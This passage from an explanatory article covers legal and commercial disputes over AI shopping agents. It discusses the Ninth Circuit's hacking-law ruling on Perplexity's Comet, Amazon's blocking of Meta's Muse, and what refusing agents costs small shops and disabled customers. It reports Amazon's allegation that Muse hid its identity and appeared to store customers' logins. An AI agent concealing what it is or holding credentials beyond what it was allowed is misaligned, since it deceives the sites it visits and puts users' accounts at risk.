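2. To access a computer means to enter it. Perplexity's servers received pictures from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but they did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers.
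3. The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.
4. If the wording was ambiguous, the court had to read it narrowly, because the same law defines a crime. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

Amazon had relied on a 2016 case involving Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social networks on one page. The same court had held the company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after a warning letter. Smith replied that the court had assumed access in that case without discussing it. He drew on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and others including Mozilla to describe how Comet works. EFF later called the result correct both legally and technically.

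The decision does not give users a general right to send an agent wherever they may go themselves. Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling is also preliminary and depends on how Comet works. The law firm Cooley notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that an agent with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a site's servers, could still break the hacking laws.

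The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, which could matter because the August ruling was limited to the facts in the record. By early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on the contract claims, and no order was known to bar Comet from Amazon.

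Amazon had meanwhile asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, its consumer agent. Meta declined, and on 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, telling users that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had accepted. Amazon also said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon had changed access to its own site, the first rung of the ladder of outcomes, but had not persuaded Perplexity or Meta to change their policies and stay away.

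### What is left for a vendor that can't sue

A small vendor loses less from the August ruling than Amazon did, because it probably couldn't have afforded the lawsuit. It does lose a way to threaten agent makers. A letter that mentioned a federal hacking law might once have worried an agent's maker, but a maker in California whose agent works like Comet can now cite the ruling in reply.

The vendor still has its contract with its customers, and the court's reasoning may make that contract more useful, because if the user is the one who enters the site, the user is also the one who breaks a rule against agents. The vendor can warn a customer or close an account without going to court. But this punishes a paying customer and not the agent's maker. Amazon suspended some customers' accounts and then reversed course, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent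 liability*. A shop with 200 regular customers would find it even harder to turn them away.

If Amazon wins on its contract claims, smaller sites could cite the decision without having paid for the lawsuit. They would still need to show that the agent's maker was bound by their terms or had wrongly caused customers to break them. Developers who release AI models under restrictive licences face much the same problem with deployers who never accepted the licence.

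A vendor can avoid some of these difficulties by limiting what any account may do, whoever is operating it. It could cap the number of searches an hour, or hold large orders until an employee has phoned the customer. GitHub's limits on pull requests work in a similar way. The vendor doesn't have to recognise agents, so it doesn't matter whether they identify themselves. These limits can't keep agents out, but they restrict the permissions an agent has in practice, which are part of how people deploy it. The limits also slow down ordinary customers.

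### Who pays for a refusal

The most obvious cost of turning agents away is lost sales. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 orders a month, 50 of them through agents, and makes a $10 profit on each. If 30 of those 50 customers would order by hand after a ban, the shop loses 20 orders, or $200 a month. The ban might still be worth it if agents cause more than $200 a month of fraud and support work. If agents placed 300 of the orders and the same share of customers left, the ban would cost $1,200 a month. Refusing agents therefore becomes more expensive as they spread, especially for shops that sell the same products as their competitors.

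Turning agents away also harms some disabled people. Someone who can't use a mouse or manage a long form may depend on an agent to complete a purchase without another person's help. A site that rejects all automated clicking excludes that customer along with the bots that buy up concert tickets. Puzzles meant to prove a visitor is human can also be a barrier. Ordinary screen readers should usually be unaffected, because they read out a page that the browser has already loaded, but assistive software will be harder to distinguish from agents as its makers add agents to it. The merchant census did not measure this harm. A site could make an exception for disabled customers, but asking them to prove a disability would be intrusive. It would usually be better to let every customer use an agent that asks for approval before it pays.

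Refusals may also favour companies large enough to negotiate. CDP Institute's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over AI Shopping Agent* observed that AI browsers threaten all online merchants but that Amazon is one of the few strong enough to push back. Its refusal can be an opening bargaining position. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, which discusses Amazon's partnership with OpenAI, speculated that OpenAI's checkout feature might turn into an Amazon buy button. But a partnership doesn't guarantee access. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Amazon planned to block OpenAI's and Google's agents too.

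A small shop is unlikely to get such an offer from OpenAI or Google. Small developers of agents are also at a disadvantage if thousands of sites admit only agents they have approved, because Google has the resources to seek permission from them all and a volunteer project doesn't. Most shops won't assess agents one by one. They will probably use their network provider's list, and the agents missing from it are likely to be those made by small developers.
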